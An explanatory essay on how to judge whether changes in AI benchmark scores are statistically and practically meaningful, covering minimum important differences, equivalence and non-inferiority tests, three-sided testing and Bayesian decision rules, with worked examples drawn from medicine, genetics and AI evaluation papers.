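With 500 questions and a score of 70%, choosing between the Wilson and normal intervals makes little difference. For the old model, the Wilson interval runs from 65.8% to 73.9% and the normal interval from 66.0% to 74.0%. The choice matters when the evaluator breaks a score down by topic, because some topics may have very few questions. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. The choice also matters when failures are so rare that even a large test finds only a few.

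## How large must a change be to matter?

A significance test can't show whether a change is important, because with enough questions almost any difference becomes significant. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this for machine translation by comparing pairs of systems on larger and larger test sets. The p-value kept falling even though the average difference in quality score stayed about the same.

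A very small difference can have a very small p-value. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares the wording of two groups of text passages. It reports a p-value below 10^−15 for a difference of 0.047 standard deviations, which is so small that the two groups overlap almost completely.

An evaluator therefore also needs a minimum magnitude, the smallest true change that would matter to the people who use the indicator. The evaluator can base it on the consequences of a change, what people notice, the spread of the scores, or convention. Much of the thinking on how to choose it comes from medicine.

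### Medicine's minimal important difference

Doctors who measure quality of life with questionnaires need to know whether a small rise in a patient's score matters. In *Measurement of health status*, Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989) compared changes in score with patients' own overall ratings of how much they had changed. They used questions about breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function in three studies of patients with chronic heart and lung disease. The smallest change that mattered, which they called the minimal clinically important difference, was about 0.5 points per question on a seven-point scale.

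According to *The anchor design of anchor-based method*, a later review, the 1989 definition has two parts. Patients must perceive the difference as beneficial, and it must be large enough to justify a change in their treatment, barring side effects and excessive cost. Changes in AI systems often meet one condition but not the other. Users may notice that a new model writes in a different style without using it any differently. If the rate of a rare, dangerous failure doubled, almost no users would notice, but the increase could justify withdrawing the model.

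### Choosing by consequences

The most direct approach is to ask what change would alter a decision or a risk estimate. Suppose a company's model answers 10 million requests a day and gives dangerous advice once per million requests. A rise to three per million adds 20 cases of dangerous advice a day, and the company can judge whether that would justify extra safeguards. For a company that handles 10,000 requests a year, the same rise adds one case every 50 years.

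A minimum size chosen this way is the easiest to defend to outsiders, but setting it requires knowing the decision and estimating the harm. Many decisions also depend on an indicator's level rather than the size of its change. If a business drops human review once a model reaches 95% accuracy, a rise from 94.8% to 95.2% changes its decision, but a rise from 80% to 90% doesn't. Someone who publishes benchmark results for thousands of users can't know all of their cut-offs, so they need another basis for the minimum.

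### Choosing by what people notice

Medical researchers call an outside standard of this kind an anchor. In 1989, the anchor was patients' ratings of their own improvement. Kocmi and colleagues used human judgements of translation quality for 6,530 pairs of systems as their anchor. For each automatic metric, they estimated how large a score difference must be for the metric and the human raters to agree on the better system in a given share of cases.

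| Metric | Difference for 70% agreement | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never reached |
| ChrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| CometKiwi | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

BLEU and ChrF count overlapping words or characters, while CometKiwi is a trained model. A one-point gain is weak evidence of better translation on BLEU but strong evidence on CometKiwi, so each metric needs its own minimum magnitude.

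The smallest change that matters may also depend on how the systems being compared are related. A 2-point BLEU gain matched the human verdict about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. A minimum that works for successive models from one company could therefore fail for models from two different companies. Almost none of the systems in the study used large language models, so these numbers may be out of date.

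An anchor is only as reliable as the judgements it is based on. Raters can agree that one translation is slightly better without caring about the difference. Patients have to remember how they felt before, so *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms* tested a method in which they compare themselves with other patients. AI users can avoid this problem by comparing two models' answers side by side. But their judgements can't serve as an anchor for things they are unable to assess, such as whether a long proof is correct.

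Medical researchers have also found that the smallest important difference differs between improvement and deterioration, as Tubach et al. note. An AI evaluator might likewise need different minimums for gains and losses, especially if people have built products that rely on the old behaviour.

An evaluator could instead report only changes larger than the typical gap between model generations. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured gains of 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, using small versions of these models and 2,000 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. A rule based on such gaps is easy to apply, but it identifies unusual changes rather than important ones. If every generation complied with 1% more harmful requests than the last, an evaluator following the rule would never report the increase. Averages can also hide losses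 that matter to some users. For example, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics.

### Choosing by the spread of scores

When no good anchor exists, medical researchers often set the minimally important difference as a fraction of the standard deviation of the scores. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003), in *Interpretation of Changes in Health-related Quality of Life*, reviewed 38 studies and found that estimates clustered around half a standard deviation. Farivar, Liu and Hays, in *Half standard deviation estimate of the minimally important difference in HRQOL scores?*, disputed the rule and favoured a figure closer to 0.3 standard deviations.

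Applying the rule to an AI benchmark requires no data beyond the scores, but the threshold depends on which standard deviation is used. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, the standard deviation across single questions is 46 points, and half of that gives a threshold of 23 points. For the coding agent, the standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points, which gives a threshold of 0.7 points. The spread among models is probably the closest equivalent to the spread among patients, but it shrinks when competitors catch up with the leader, which would lower the threshold.

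When a change is measured in standard deviations, its size depends on how much the scores vary. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), giving a small Llama model a few worked examples raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 86.6%, a gain of 10.98 standard deviations. By convention, anything above 1.2 counts as very large. The gain was large by any measure, but the model's scores varied so little that a gain of just 3.7 percentage points would also have qualified. In *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), differences between multilingual models looked much smaller once the calculation included variation between languages.

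Cacioli's study applies the Reliable Change Index, a spread-based method, to AI. Clinical psychologists use the index to decide whether an individual patient has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli treated each benchmark question as a patient and collected ten answers to it from each model. The smallest change that counted as reliable was 0.167 for the Llama pair and 0.107 for the Qwen pair. The Qwen threshold is lower because those models answered more consistently, but that doesn't make small changes in them more important.

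Using one cut-off for all questions also causes false alarms. With ten answers per question, accuracy changes in steps of 0.1, so either cut-off requires a difference of at least two answers. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise varies with difficulty and describes the index as a simple approximation.

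A deeper objection is that spread measures what a test can detect, but people may care about smaller changes than that, or only about larger ones. Turner, Schünemann and colleagues compared the smallest detectable change with the smallest important one on two quality-of-life questionnaires and two physician-rated indices of disease activity. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*. *Establishing minimal clinically important differences for the Quality of Life Instrument* recommends using an anchor where a suitable one exists and the spread only where it doesn't. The same order makes sense for AI.

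### Choosing by convention

Researchers can also adopt a threshold that others already use, such as the cut-offs for "large" effects or the customary 2% below which accuracy losses count as negligible. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) uses a minimum of 20 points for changes on individual questions.

A conventional threshold makes studies comparable, and an evaluator can't easily adjust it to suit a result. But it may have no justification beyond habit. Translation researchers long relied on rules of thumb about how many BLEU points make a real improvement. Kocmi and colleagues cite Marie and colleagues' survey of 769 papers, which suggested that these rules may have no scientific basis. A convention is most useful as a fallback for an indicator with no obvious decision or anchor.

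### Points, ratios, log-odds and doublings

The minimum magnitude also needs a scale, such as percentage points or the share of errors removed. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 52% and a rise from 97% to 99% are both 2 points, but the first removes 4% of the errors and the second removes two-thirds of them. A business that corrects every error by hand would barely notice the first change but would save most of that work with the second.

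Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Here are four changes on each scale.

| Accuracy before and after | Change in points | Errors after ÷ errors before | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | +2 | 0.96 | +0.08 |
| 70% to 73% | +3 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| 97% to 99% | +2 | 0.33 | +1.12 |
| 99.99% to 99.97% | −0.02 | 3.0 | −1.10 |

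For capability scores in the middle of the range, percentage points work well and are easy to understand. Log-odds add little there, because one percentage point changes them by similar amounts, 0.04 at 50% accuracy and 0.06 at 80%. Near 97%, one point changes them by about 0.34, so log-odds are better for an indicator that will climb from the middle of the range towards the top. Log-odds also treat successes and failures symmetrically, whereas the ratio of error rates depends only on failures.

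Log-odds and error ratios both magnify the effect of small flaws in a benchmark when scores are near 100%. On 500 questions, a rise from 97% to 99% means 5 errors instead of 15, and a few mistakes in the answer key could produce or hide that change. An alternative is to combine many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. A minimum change on that scale would still have to be translated into terms users recognise.

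Doublings are a good unit for changes in task horizon, the length of task a model can complete, usually measured by how long a skilled person would need. A 30-minute gain quadruples a 10-minute horizon but adds only 5% to a 10-hour one. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new horizon to the old one, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as going from 10 to 20 hours. If half a doubling is the smallest change that matters, the horizon must grow by at least about 41%. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration in AI progress is also a ratio.

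For rare failures, evaluators should report both the ratio and the expected number of extra failures. A rise from 0.01% to 0.03% sounds alarming when described as a tripling and trivial when described as 0.02 percentage points. The ratio shows how much the model's behaviour has changed, and the expected number of extra failures shows how much harm might follow.

Converting an odds ratio to percentage points requires a starting rate. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of how people review code written by humans and by AI agents, set one of its minimums at an odds ratio of 1.15 for each tenfold increase in size. The behaviour it measured had a low starting rate, so this meant a change of about one percentage point. The same ratio would raise a rate of 50% to 53.5%.

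### A threshold declared after the first results

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models used as judges of text give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded. The 25 judges graded 880 items across four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries, choosing the more relevant of two passages and choosing the better of two responses. Each judge graded each item twice under each of two wordings. The indicator is the rate of agreement between wordings minus the rate between repeats of the same wording, so a negative value means that rewording lowers agreement further than the judge's own inconsistency already does.

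Testing this indicator against zero reveals very little, because its true value is almost never exactly zero. Any difference between the two wordings in a judge's chance of answering yes, however slight, makes the expected value negative. For example, a judge that answers yes 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other agrees with itself 75% of the time on average when the wording stays the same, and 74% of the time when it changes. The team therefore treated a loss of less than 0.02, or 2 percentage points, as not practically meaningful, and tested whether the average loss on each task was larger than that.

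Its main test accounts for similarities between models from the same company. The last column below is calculated from the published averages and standard errors. It shows the largest minimum magnitude that each result would exceed in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Task | Average loss of agreement | Largest minimum the result exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 18.1 points | about 13 points |
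| Factuality | 5.7 points | about 3.4 points |
| Preference | 4.5 points | about 2.2 points |
| Relevance | 3.4 points | about 1.5 points |

The column does not correct for testing four tasks at once. With that correction, preference no longer exceeds 2 points, so the paper claims a meaningful effect only for coherence and factuality. The paper's p-value for preference, 0.042, is labeled "corrected" but matches an uncorrected calculation. Correcting it gives 0.083, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion. All four tasks would have passed with a minimum of 1 point, but only coherence would have passed with a minimum of 5.

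The 2-point threshold thus decided the verdict for some tasks, and the team chose it after seeing the first judge's results. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose this and call the threshold declared rather than pre-registered. Nothing suggests that they chose it to get a particular answer, but readers can't check, as they could have if the team had published the threshold before running any judge.

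Most of the individual tests were also too small for the threshold. Going by the published intervals, only a handful of the 87 usable combinations of judge and task could have reliably detected a loss of 2 points. In 36 of them, the estimate was below the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, so the team drew its main conclusions from averages over many judges. It also found that the same threshold is easier to cross on some tasks than on others. Judges rated coherence on a five-point scale, which gave them more ways to change their answers, and reducing the scale to high or low cut the average loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points.

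Evaluators can avoid undersized tests by deciding the smallest change that matters before choosing the number of questions. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) similarly recommends making shortened benchmarks large enough to separate models that differ by the amount evaluators care about, such as 5 points. For a typical pair of models scoring around 70%, detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time takes about 660 questions, and detecting a 2-point difference as often takes about 4,100.

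A threshold fixed in advance can still be based on earlier data. In its plan, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* based another of its minimums on the size of an effect in an earlier round of the research. This is legitimate because the earlier data did not include the results that would be compared with the threshold.

Evaluators should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable thresholds. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) did this with thresholds of 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points. One effect passed in all eight combinations of model and subject at thresholds up to 7.5 points, and in seven at 10. Another passed in five of the eight at 2.5 points but only two at 10. Readers can therefore rely on the first finding at any of these thresholds, while the second depends on which one is used. Evaluators should include the alternative thresholds in their plan, because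 otherwise they could choose a range that makes a fragile result look solid.

### The objection that every threshold is arbitrary

Kocmi and colleagues say that all acceptance thresholds are arbitrary, citing Plonsky and Oswald, who studied effect sizes in language-learning research. This is partly right, since no fact makes 2 points the correct minimum and 2.5 a mistake.

An evaluator who drops the minimum and reports every statistically significant change still has a threshold, set by the size of the benchmark. For a typical pair of models scoring around 70%, a change must reach about 4 points to be significant on 500 questions, 1.3 points on 5,000 questions and 0.4 points on 50,000. Benchmark size usually reflects cost and convenience, so two evaluators who test the same models on benchmarks of different sizes would report different changes for reasons unrelated to importance.

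This reply shows that some threshold is unavoidable, but it doesn't justify any particular one, so evaluators still have to give reasons for theirs. They should also publish the estimate and its interval so that readers with other priorities can apply their own minimum. The exact minimum often doesn't affect the verdict. In the running example, the interval for a typical pair of models runs from −1 to +7 points, so the verdict is undecided whether the minimum is 1, 2 or 3 points.

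## How can statistical significance and minimum size be combined in one rule?

An evaluator who has measured the noise and chosen a minimum magnitude still needs a rule that combines them. Statisticians in medicine, genetics and psychology have proposed several, which can lead to different conclusions from the same data. The comparison below uses the closely matched pair of models from the running example. The new model correctly answered 30 questions that the old model got wrong, and got 15 wrong that the old model had answered correctly. Its score therefore rose by 3 points, with a paired standard error of 1.335 points. The minimum magnitude is 2 points.

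### Two separate filters

The simplest rule is the double criterion, under which the evaluator reports a change if the estimate differs significantly from zero and is at least as large as the minimum. The running example meets both conditions, since the p-value is 0.025 and the estimate of 3 is above the minimum of 2.

Drug companies use a rule that requires both statistical significance and a minimum effect size in early trials to decide whether to keep developing a drug. *Beyond p-values* (Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander, 2019) describes a lung-cancer trial where success required a one-sided p-value of at most 0.1 and an estimated reduction of at least 30% in the rate of disease progression or death. The size requirement came from discussions with clinicians and others, who thought a drug would have to give patients at least about two extra months without progression to be meaningful.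 The company continues development if the drug meets both criteria and stops if it meets neither. If the drug meets only one, the result is inconclusive and the company looks at other evidence.

The size of the test determines which filter is harder to pass. The two are equally hard when the number of questions is

n = 1.96² × σ² / m²

where σ² is the variance of the paired difference on a single question and m is the minimum magnitude. In the running example this is about 860 questions. On a 500-question benchmark, a gain must reach 2.6 points to be significant, so the 2-point minimum has no effect. Roychoudhury and colleagues require at least n observations, and 500 questions would be too few for their design.

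Passing both filters does not show that the true change reaches the minimum. If the true gain is exactly the 2-point minimum, the estimate passes both filters about 32% of the time on a 500-question test. With 5,000 or more questions, it passes 50% of the time, because the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true gain. The estimates reported from the 500-question test would average about 3.5 points, because low estimates aren't significant and go unreported.

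Roychoudhury and colleagues defend the 50% rate by arguing that any other rate would bias the decision in one direction at the exact boundary between continuing and stopping. That is reasonable when the two mistakes are about equally serious, but less so when an evaluator wants to tell the public that a model has improved by at least 2 points, because a claim that passes half the time at the boundary has little evidence behind it.

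They also warn against setting the minimum estimate for success at the change the trial was designed to detect. For this pair of models, a 500-question test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.7 points. If the evaluator required an estimate of at least 3.7 points, the chance of reporting that gain would drop to 50%.

### Testing against the minimum itself

A minimum-effect test replaces the two filters with one test. The usual null hypothesis, the claim that the data must contradict, is that nothing has changed. Here it is that the true gain is no larger than the minimum. The evaluator subtracts the minimum from the estimate and divides by the standard error:

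z = (3 − 2) / 1.335 = 0.75

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a z-score of at least 1.645, so the 3-point gain fails, with a p-value of 0.23. To pass, the estimated gain would have to be at least 4.2 points, or the minimum would have to be 0.8 points or less.

The best-known argument for this test over the double criterion comes from genetics. Biologists who compare the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of cells want to find the genes whose activity changed by a worthwhile amount. Many of these biologists selected genes with both a small p-value and a fold change (the ratio of activity in the two groups) above a cut-off such as 1.5. McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, call such combinations ad hoc. The fold-change cut-off ignores how noisy each gene's measurement is, so a gene that passes it in one experiment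 may not pass it in another. Adding the cut-off also lowers the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, by an unknown amount.

Later guides to edgeR, a program for analysing gene activity, make a different complaint. *From reads to genes to pathways* and *edgeR v4* warn that applying both cut-offs at once favours genes with low activity and fails to control the false discovery rate correctly. The two complaints are compatible if "false" means something different in each. When a false alarm means reporting a gene that has not changed at all, a second filter can only help. When it also includes changes too small to matter, the two filters don't guarantee a limit on false alarms. The same is true of benchmarks. On 500 questions, the double criterion is met 2.5% of the time if nothing has changed, but almost 32% of the time if the true gain is just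 under 2 points.

TREAT, McCarthy and Smyth's method, tests for changes in both directions. It calculates how often a result at least this far from zero would occur if the true change were right at the threshold, which is the hardest case to rule out. For a benchmark, with d as the observed change, the calculation is approximately

p = P(Z > (|d| − m)/SE) + P(Z > (|d| + m)/SE)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The second term covers results in the opposite direction and is negligible here. If m is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary two-sided test.

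McCarthy and Smyth simulated 1,000 experiments with 15,000 genes each and checked how well six methods ranked the genes that had truly changed by more than 1.5-fold. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen gene with such a change above one without. TREAT scored 0.9970, compared with 0.9963 and 0.9944 for two versions of the double filter, and it also came first on real data. The improvement in ranking is small, and the stronger reason to prefer TREAT is that its p-values, unlike the double filter's, test the claim the biologist wants to make, that a gene's change exceeds the minimum size.

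A rule that gives that assurance also misses more changes. The table shows how often each rule would report an improvement, with a minimum of 2 points and the variance held constant.

| True gain | Double criterion, 500 questions | Minimum-effect test, 500 questions | Double criterion, 5,000 questions | Minimum-effect test, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
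| 1 point | 11% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 2 points | 32% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 points | 61% | 19% | 99% | 77% |
| 5 points | 96% | 73% | 100% | 100% |

On 500 questions, the minimum-effect test would miss a true gain of 3 points about four times in five. *A framework to assess the impact of applying formal criteria* (Vach and Gladstone, 2013) examined the same trade-off in medical trials and found that a trial with 90% power often has a rather low risk of accepting a treatment whose effect is too small to matter, even without a size criterion. Adding one lowers that risk further but means rejecting useful treatments more often. This finding doesn't apply to a benchmark with tens of thousands of questions, which has far more power than it needs to detect an important change.

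An evaluator can recover some of the lost power by setting a lower minimum. McCarthy and Smyth recommend choosing the value below which a change is definitely of no interest, because estimates have to exceed it by some margin to pass. When they reanalyzed a cancer-drug experiment, requiring only a 10% change in activity shortened the list of genes from 2,025 to 1,320. The minimum-effect test and the double criterion therefore call for different minimums. A 2-point minimum in the double criterion is the smallest estimate that interests the evaluator, while in the minimum-effect test it is the largest true change the evaluator is prepared to ignore.

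### Showing that nothing important has changed

A failed minimum-effect test doesn't show that the change is unimportant. Researchers often misread ordinary significance tests in a similar way. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test can show that a difference is smaller than the minimum. The most common version uses two one-sided tests. For a minimum of 2 points, the evaluator tests whether the data rule out a loss of 2 points or more, and then does the same for a gain. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the models are practically equivalent. In the running example, the data easily rule out the loss (z = 3.75). They can't rule out the gain because the estimate itself is above 2 points, so the equivalence test fails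 too.

Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 points, so the evaluator can check the interval instead. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side. Here the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the tests do not both succeed.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates equivalence testing with heart rates. Two small groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data were too noisy to rule out a difference of 3 beats per minute, the chosen bound. Another comparison, with many more measurements, was also not significant, but this time the equivalence test ruled out a difference that large.

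Equivalence tests need a lot of data. With 500 questions and a standard error of 1.335 points, the 90% interval is 4.4 points wide, so it can't fit into the 4-point range between −2 and +2. Even two models with identical scores would fail. If the true change is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ² / m²

which is about 1,900 for this pair of models and 4,500 for a typical pair scoring around 70%.

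Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for the bounds should use the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. For a 500-question benchmark, this would give bounds of about 3.9 points. This rule may help psychologists get started, but it is a poor one for AI developers, who could call larger changes negligible by running smaller tests.

### One interval and three verdicts

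The minimum-effect test and the equivalence test can be combined into one rule, which *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) calls three-sided testing. It checks whether an effect lies significantly below, within or above the range of negligible values. An evaluator needs only the 90% interval to apply it. The verdict is "changed" if the whole interval lies above +2 points or below −2 points, "practically unchanged" if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points, and "undecided" otherwise.

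The running example is undecided, because its interval of 0.8 to 5.2 points includes gains above and below the minimum. The evaluator can add that the model has probably improved, since the interval excludes zero, but that the gain may be too small to matter. If the true gain is 3 points, the evaluator would need about 5,500 questions for an 80% chance of a "changed" verdict.

With this rule, the evaluator calls an unimportant change important, or an important one negligible, at most about 5% of the time. But if the minimum is much smaller than the standard error, the rate of wrong "changed" verdicts can approach 10%, because the interval can miss the true change in either direction.

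More data won't settle the question if the true gain is exactly 2 points, because the interval rule will still leave the result undecided about 90% of the time at any large sample size. The double criterion would give an answer, but yes and no would be about equally likely. I think the interval rule is better for public reports because readers can see when the evidence is insufficient. The double criterion is more useful for choosing which results to investigate further, where a wrong choice leads only to some extra testing.

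### The Bayesian version

Bayesian statisticians have a similar rule. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible change was before the test, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (Kruschke, 2018) compares the posterior's 95% highest-density interval, which contains the most plausible values, with a region of practical equivalence, the range of changes too small to matter. If the interval lies entirely outside the region, the evaluator concludes that the change is large enough to matter. If it lies entirely inside, the evaluator accepts that nothing important has changed. Otherwise, the evaluator makes no decision.

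If all changes were equally plausible beforehand, the interval for the running example is 0.4 to 5.6 points, so there is again no decision. Unlike a p-value, the posterior also gives the probability that the true gain exceeds 2 points, which here is 77%.

This probability depends on the prior. Suppose earlier updates of this kind had changed scores by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Using that history as the prior lowers the estimated gain to 2.1 points and the probability that it exceeds the minimum to 53%. An evaluator with good records of earlier updates should probably use them. But a developer that chooses the prior for its own safety report can also influence the verdict that way, so the prior needs to be fixed in advance, along with the minimum.

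In *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024) point out that the highest-density interval depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model fails twice in 1,000 trials and all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand. The interval calculated on the rate itself runs from about 0.3 to 6.4 failures per thousand. If it is calculated on a logarithmic scale and converted back, it runs from about 0.7 to 7.9. A limit of 7 per thousand is outside the first interval but inside the second, even though the data and the beliefs are the same.

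The problem is small for scores in the middle of the range, where the posterior is nearly symmetrical, but it can matter for rare failures. Evaluators can avoid it by using the posterior probability of an important change, or an interval that leaves 2.5% of the posterior on each side, because neither depends on the scale.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from weak evidence. In an ordinary significance test, the evaluator assumes that nothing has changed until the data show otherwise. If the indicator measures safety failures, this assumption favours the developer of the new model, because a small or noisy test will rarely show a significant worsening.

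Suppose an old model complied with 20 of 500 harmful requests (4.0%) and a new model with 27 (5.4%). The new model complied with 16 requests the old one had refused, and refused 9 the old one had fulfilled. The rise of 1.4 points has a standard error of 1.0 point and a p-value of 0.16. The developer could truthfully write that harmful compliance did not rise significantly, and many readers would conclude that the new model is as safe as the old one.

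To support that conclusion, the developer needs a non-inferiority test, which *Magnitude Based Inference in R and SAS* (2020) describes as a test of whether something is no worse than a set margin. The null hypothesis is that safety has worsened by at least the margin, and the developer needs enough data to reject it. With a margin of 2 points, the upper end of the 90% interval for the rise must be below 2. Here it is 3.0, so the developer has not shown that safety was maintained.

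A non-inferiority test is one half of an equivalence test. The other half would rule out a large improvement, which is unnecessary before releasing a safer model. Leaving it out also reduces the number of requests needed. If two models have equal true rates but behave differently on 5% of requests, about 770 requests give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 2-percentage-point margin.

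Non-inferiority tests also give developers a reason to test more. With only 50 requests, a worsening would have to reach about 6 points to be significant, so a developer who relied on the significance test would benefit from the small sample. The same developer could never show non-inferiority with so few requests, because even equal scores would leave an upper limit of about 5 points on the worsening.

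A safety indicator can fail the non-inferiority test without having worsened, so it is often right to collect more data before deciding whether to warn the public. The margin also has to apply to the total change since a fixed earlier model. Otherwise, five successive models could each be 1.5 points worse than the one before and, given enough data, all pass a 2-point margin, even though the failure rate rose by 7.5 points in total.

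### When a real loss is too small to matter

Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test to check models that engineers have modified to run more efficiently. Like the exact test on the running example's 45 changed questions, it treats each question that only one version answers correctly as a fair coin toss. If b is the number of questions that only the original answers correctly and c is the number that only the modified version does, the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses.

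They tested modified versions of several open-weight models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions, or 20,282 for the largest model. The table applies the interval rule, again with a minimum of 2 points, to some of the published losses and standard errors, which are pooled over all the benchmarks.

| Modified version | Loss of accuracy | 90% interval | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified, run again | −0.02 points | −0.14 to 0.10 | 0.63 | Practically unchanged |
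| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 points | 0.06 to 0.52 | 0.025 | Practically unchanged |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 points | 0.48 to 1.10 | 0.00002 | Practically unchanged |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 points | 1.37 to 2.09 | below 0.00001 | Undecided |
| Llama 3.1 8B base model, half its weights removed | 2.59 points | 2.11 to 3.07 | below 0.00001 | Changed |

The cache holds the model's intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Storing it in 8-bit numbers significantly reduced the accuracy of both models, but someone who cares only about losses of 2 points could still use either. Tomek and colleagues describe this kind of result as statistically detectable but practically irrelevant. Kübler and colleagues say that a model can remain useful despite some loss of accuracy, given what the modification saves. Their test suits an engineer who needs a change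 to be lossless, since even a small real loss may indicate a bug. A customer choosing between two versions also needs a minimum size for the difference.

The number of questions on which two versions differ is not a good substitute for either test. Running the unmodified 8B model again, or on different software or hardware, switched 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers between right and wrong, without a significant loss of accuracy. One 8-bit version of the model had practically the same accuracy as the original, even though the two differed on 8.7% of questions, almost as many as for the version with the 8-bit cache (9.0%).

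A test needs more questions when the versions differ on a larger share of them. Kübler and colleagues show that statistical power depends on √(N/f) × δ, where N is the number of questions, f is the share on which the versions differ and δ is the loss. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 points, an evaluator would need about 108,000 questions if the versions differ on 4% of them and about 271,000 if they differ on 10%.

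Questions that both versions always get right, or always get wrong, contribute nothing to this test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing them. They cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 6,807 and kept 1,662 of the 1,864 differences between the original 8B model and the version with the 8-bit cache. Removing questions barely affects significance, but it changes the loss in percentage points. A loss of 2 points on the full benchmark becomes about 3.5 points on the shortened one if none of the removed questions would have differed. An evaluator who shortens a benchmark therefore has to adjust the minimum magnitude too.

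### Changes hidden beneath a steady average

All the rules so far apply to a model's average score, which can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu measured this by giving three OpenAI models, GPT‑5.4, GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions, 50 times each, between 30 July and 13 August 2026. Of these questions, 500 came from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge; 100 from Omni-MATH, a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems; and 300 from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

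One study counted a question as reliably better or worse after an upgrade only if the change met two criteria. The number of correct answers out of 50 before and after the upgrade had to differ significantly on Fisher's exact test, with the false discovery rate held at 5%, and the share of correct answers had to change by at least 20 percentage points. Questions whose 95% interval for the change lay entirely between −20 and +20 points counted as practically equivalent, and the rest were inconclusive. In all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark, some questions reliably improved and others reliably got worse.

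| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
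| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The upgrade from GPT‑5.5 to Sol raised the average SuperGPQA score by 1.4 points, less than the 2-point minimum in the running example. However, results improved on 38 questions and got worse on 22.

To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 answers to each question from the two models, divided them randomly into two groups of 50 and reran the whole procedure. They did this 1,000 times for each combination. In at least 95% of the repetitions, the procedure found no reliable changes, so random variation between answers can't explain the results.

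The check covers only questions that haven't changed at all. McCarthy and Smyth's criticism of double filters still applies, because the true change on some reported questions may be less than 20 points. For a question that both models get right about half the time, the difference has a standard error of 10 points, so an observed change of 20 points could come from a much smaller true change.

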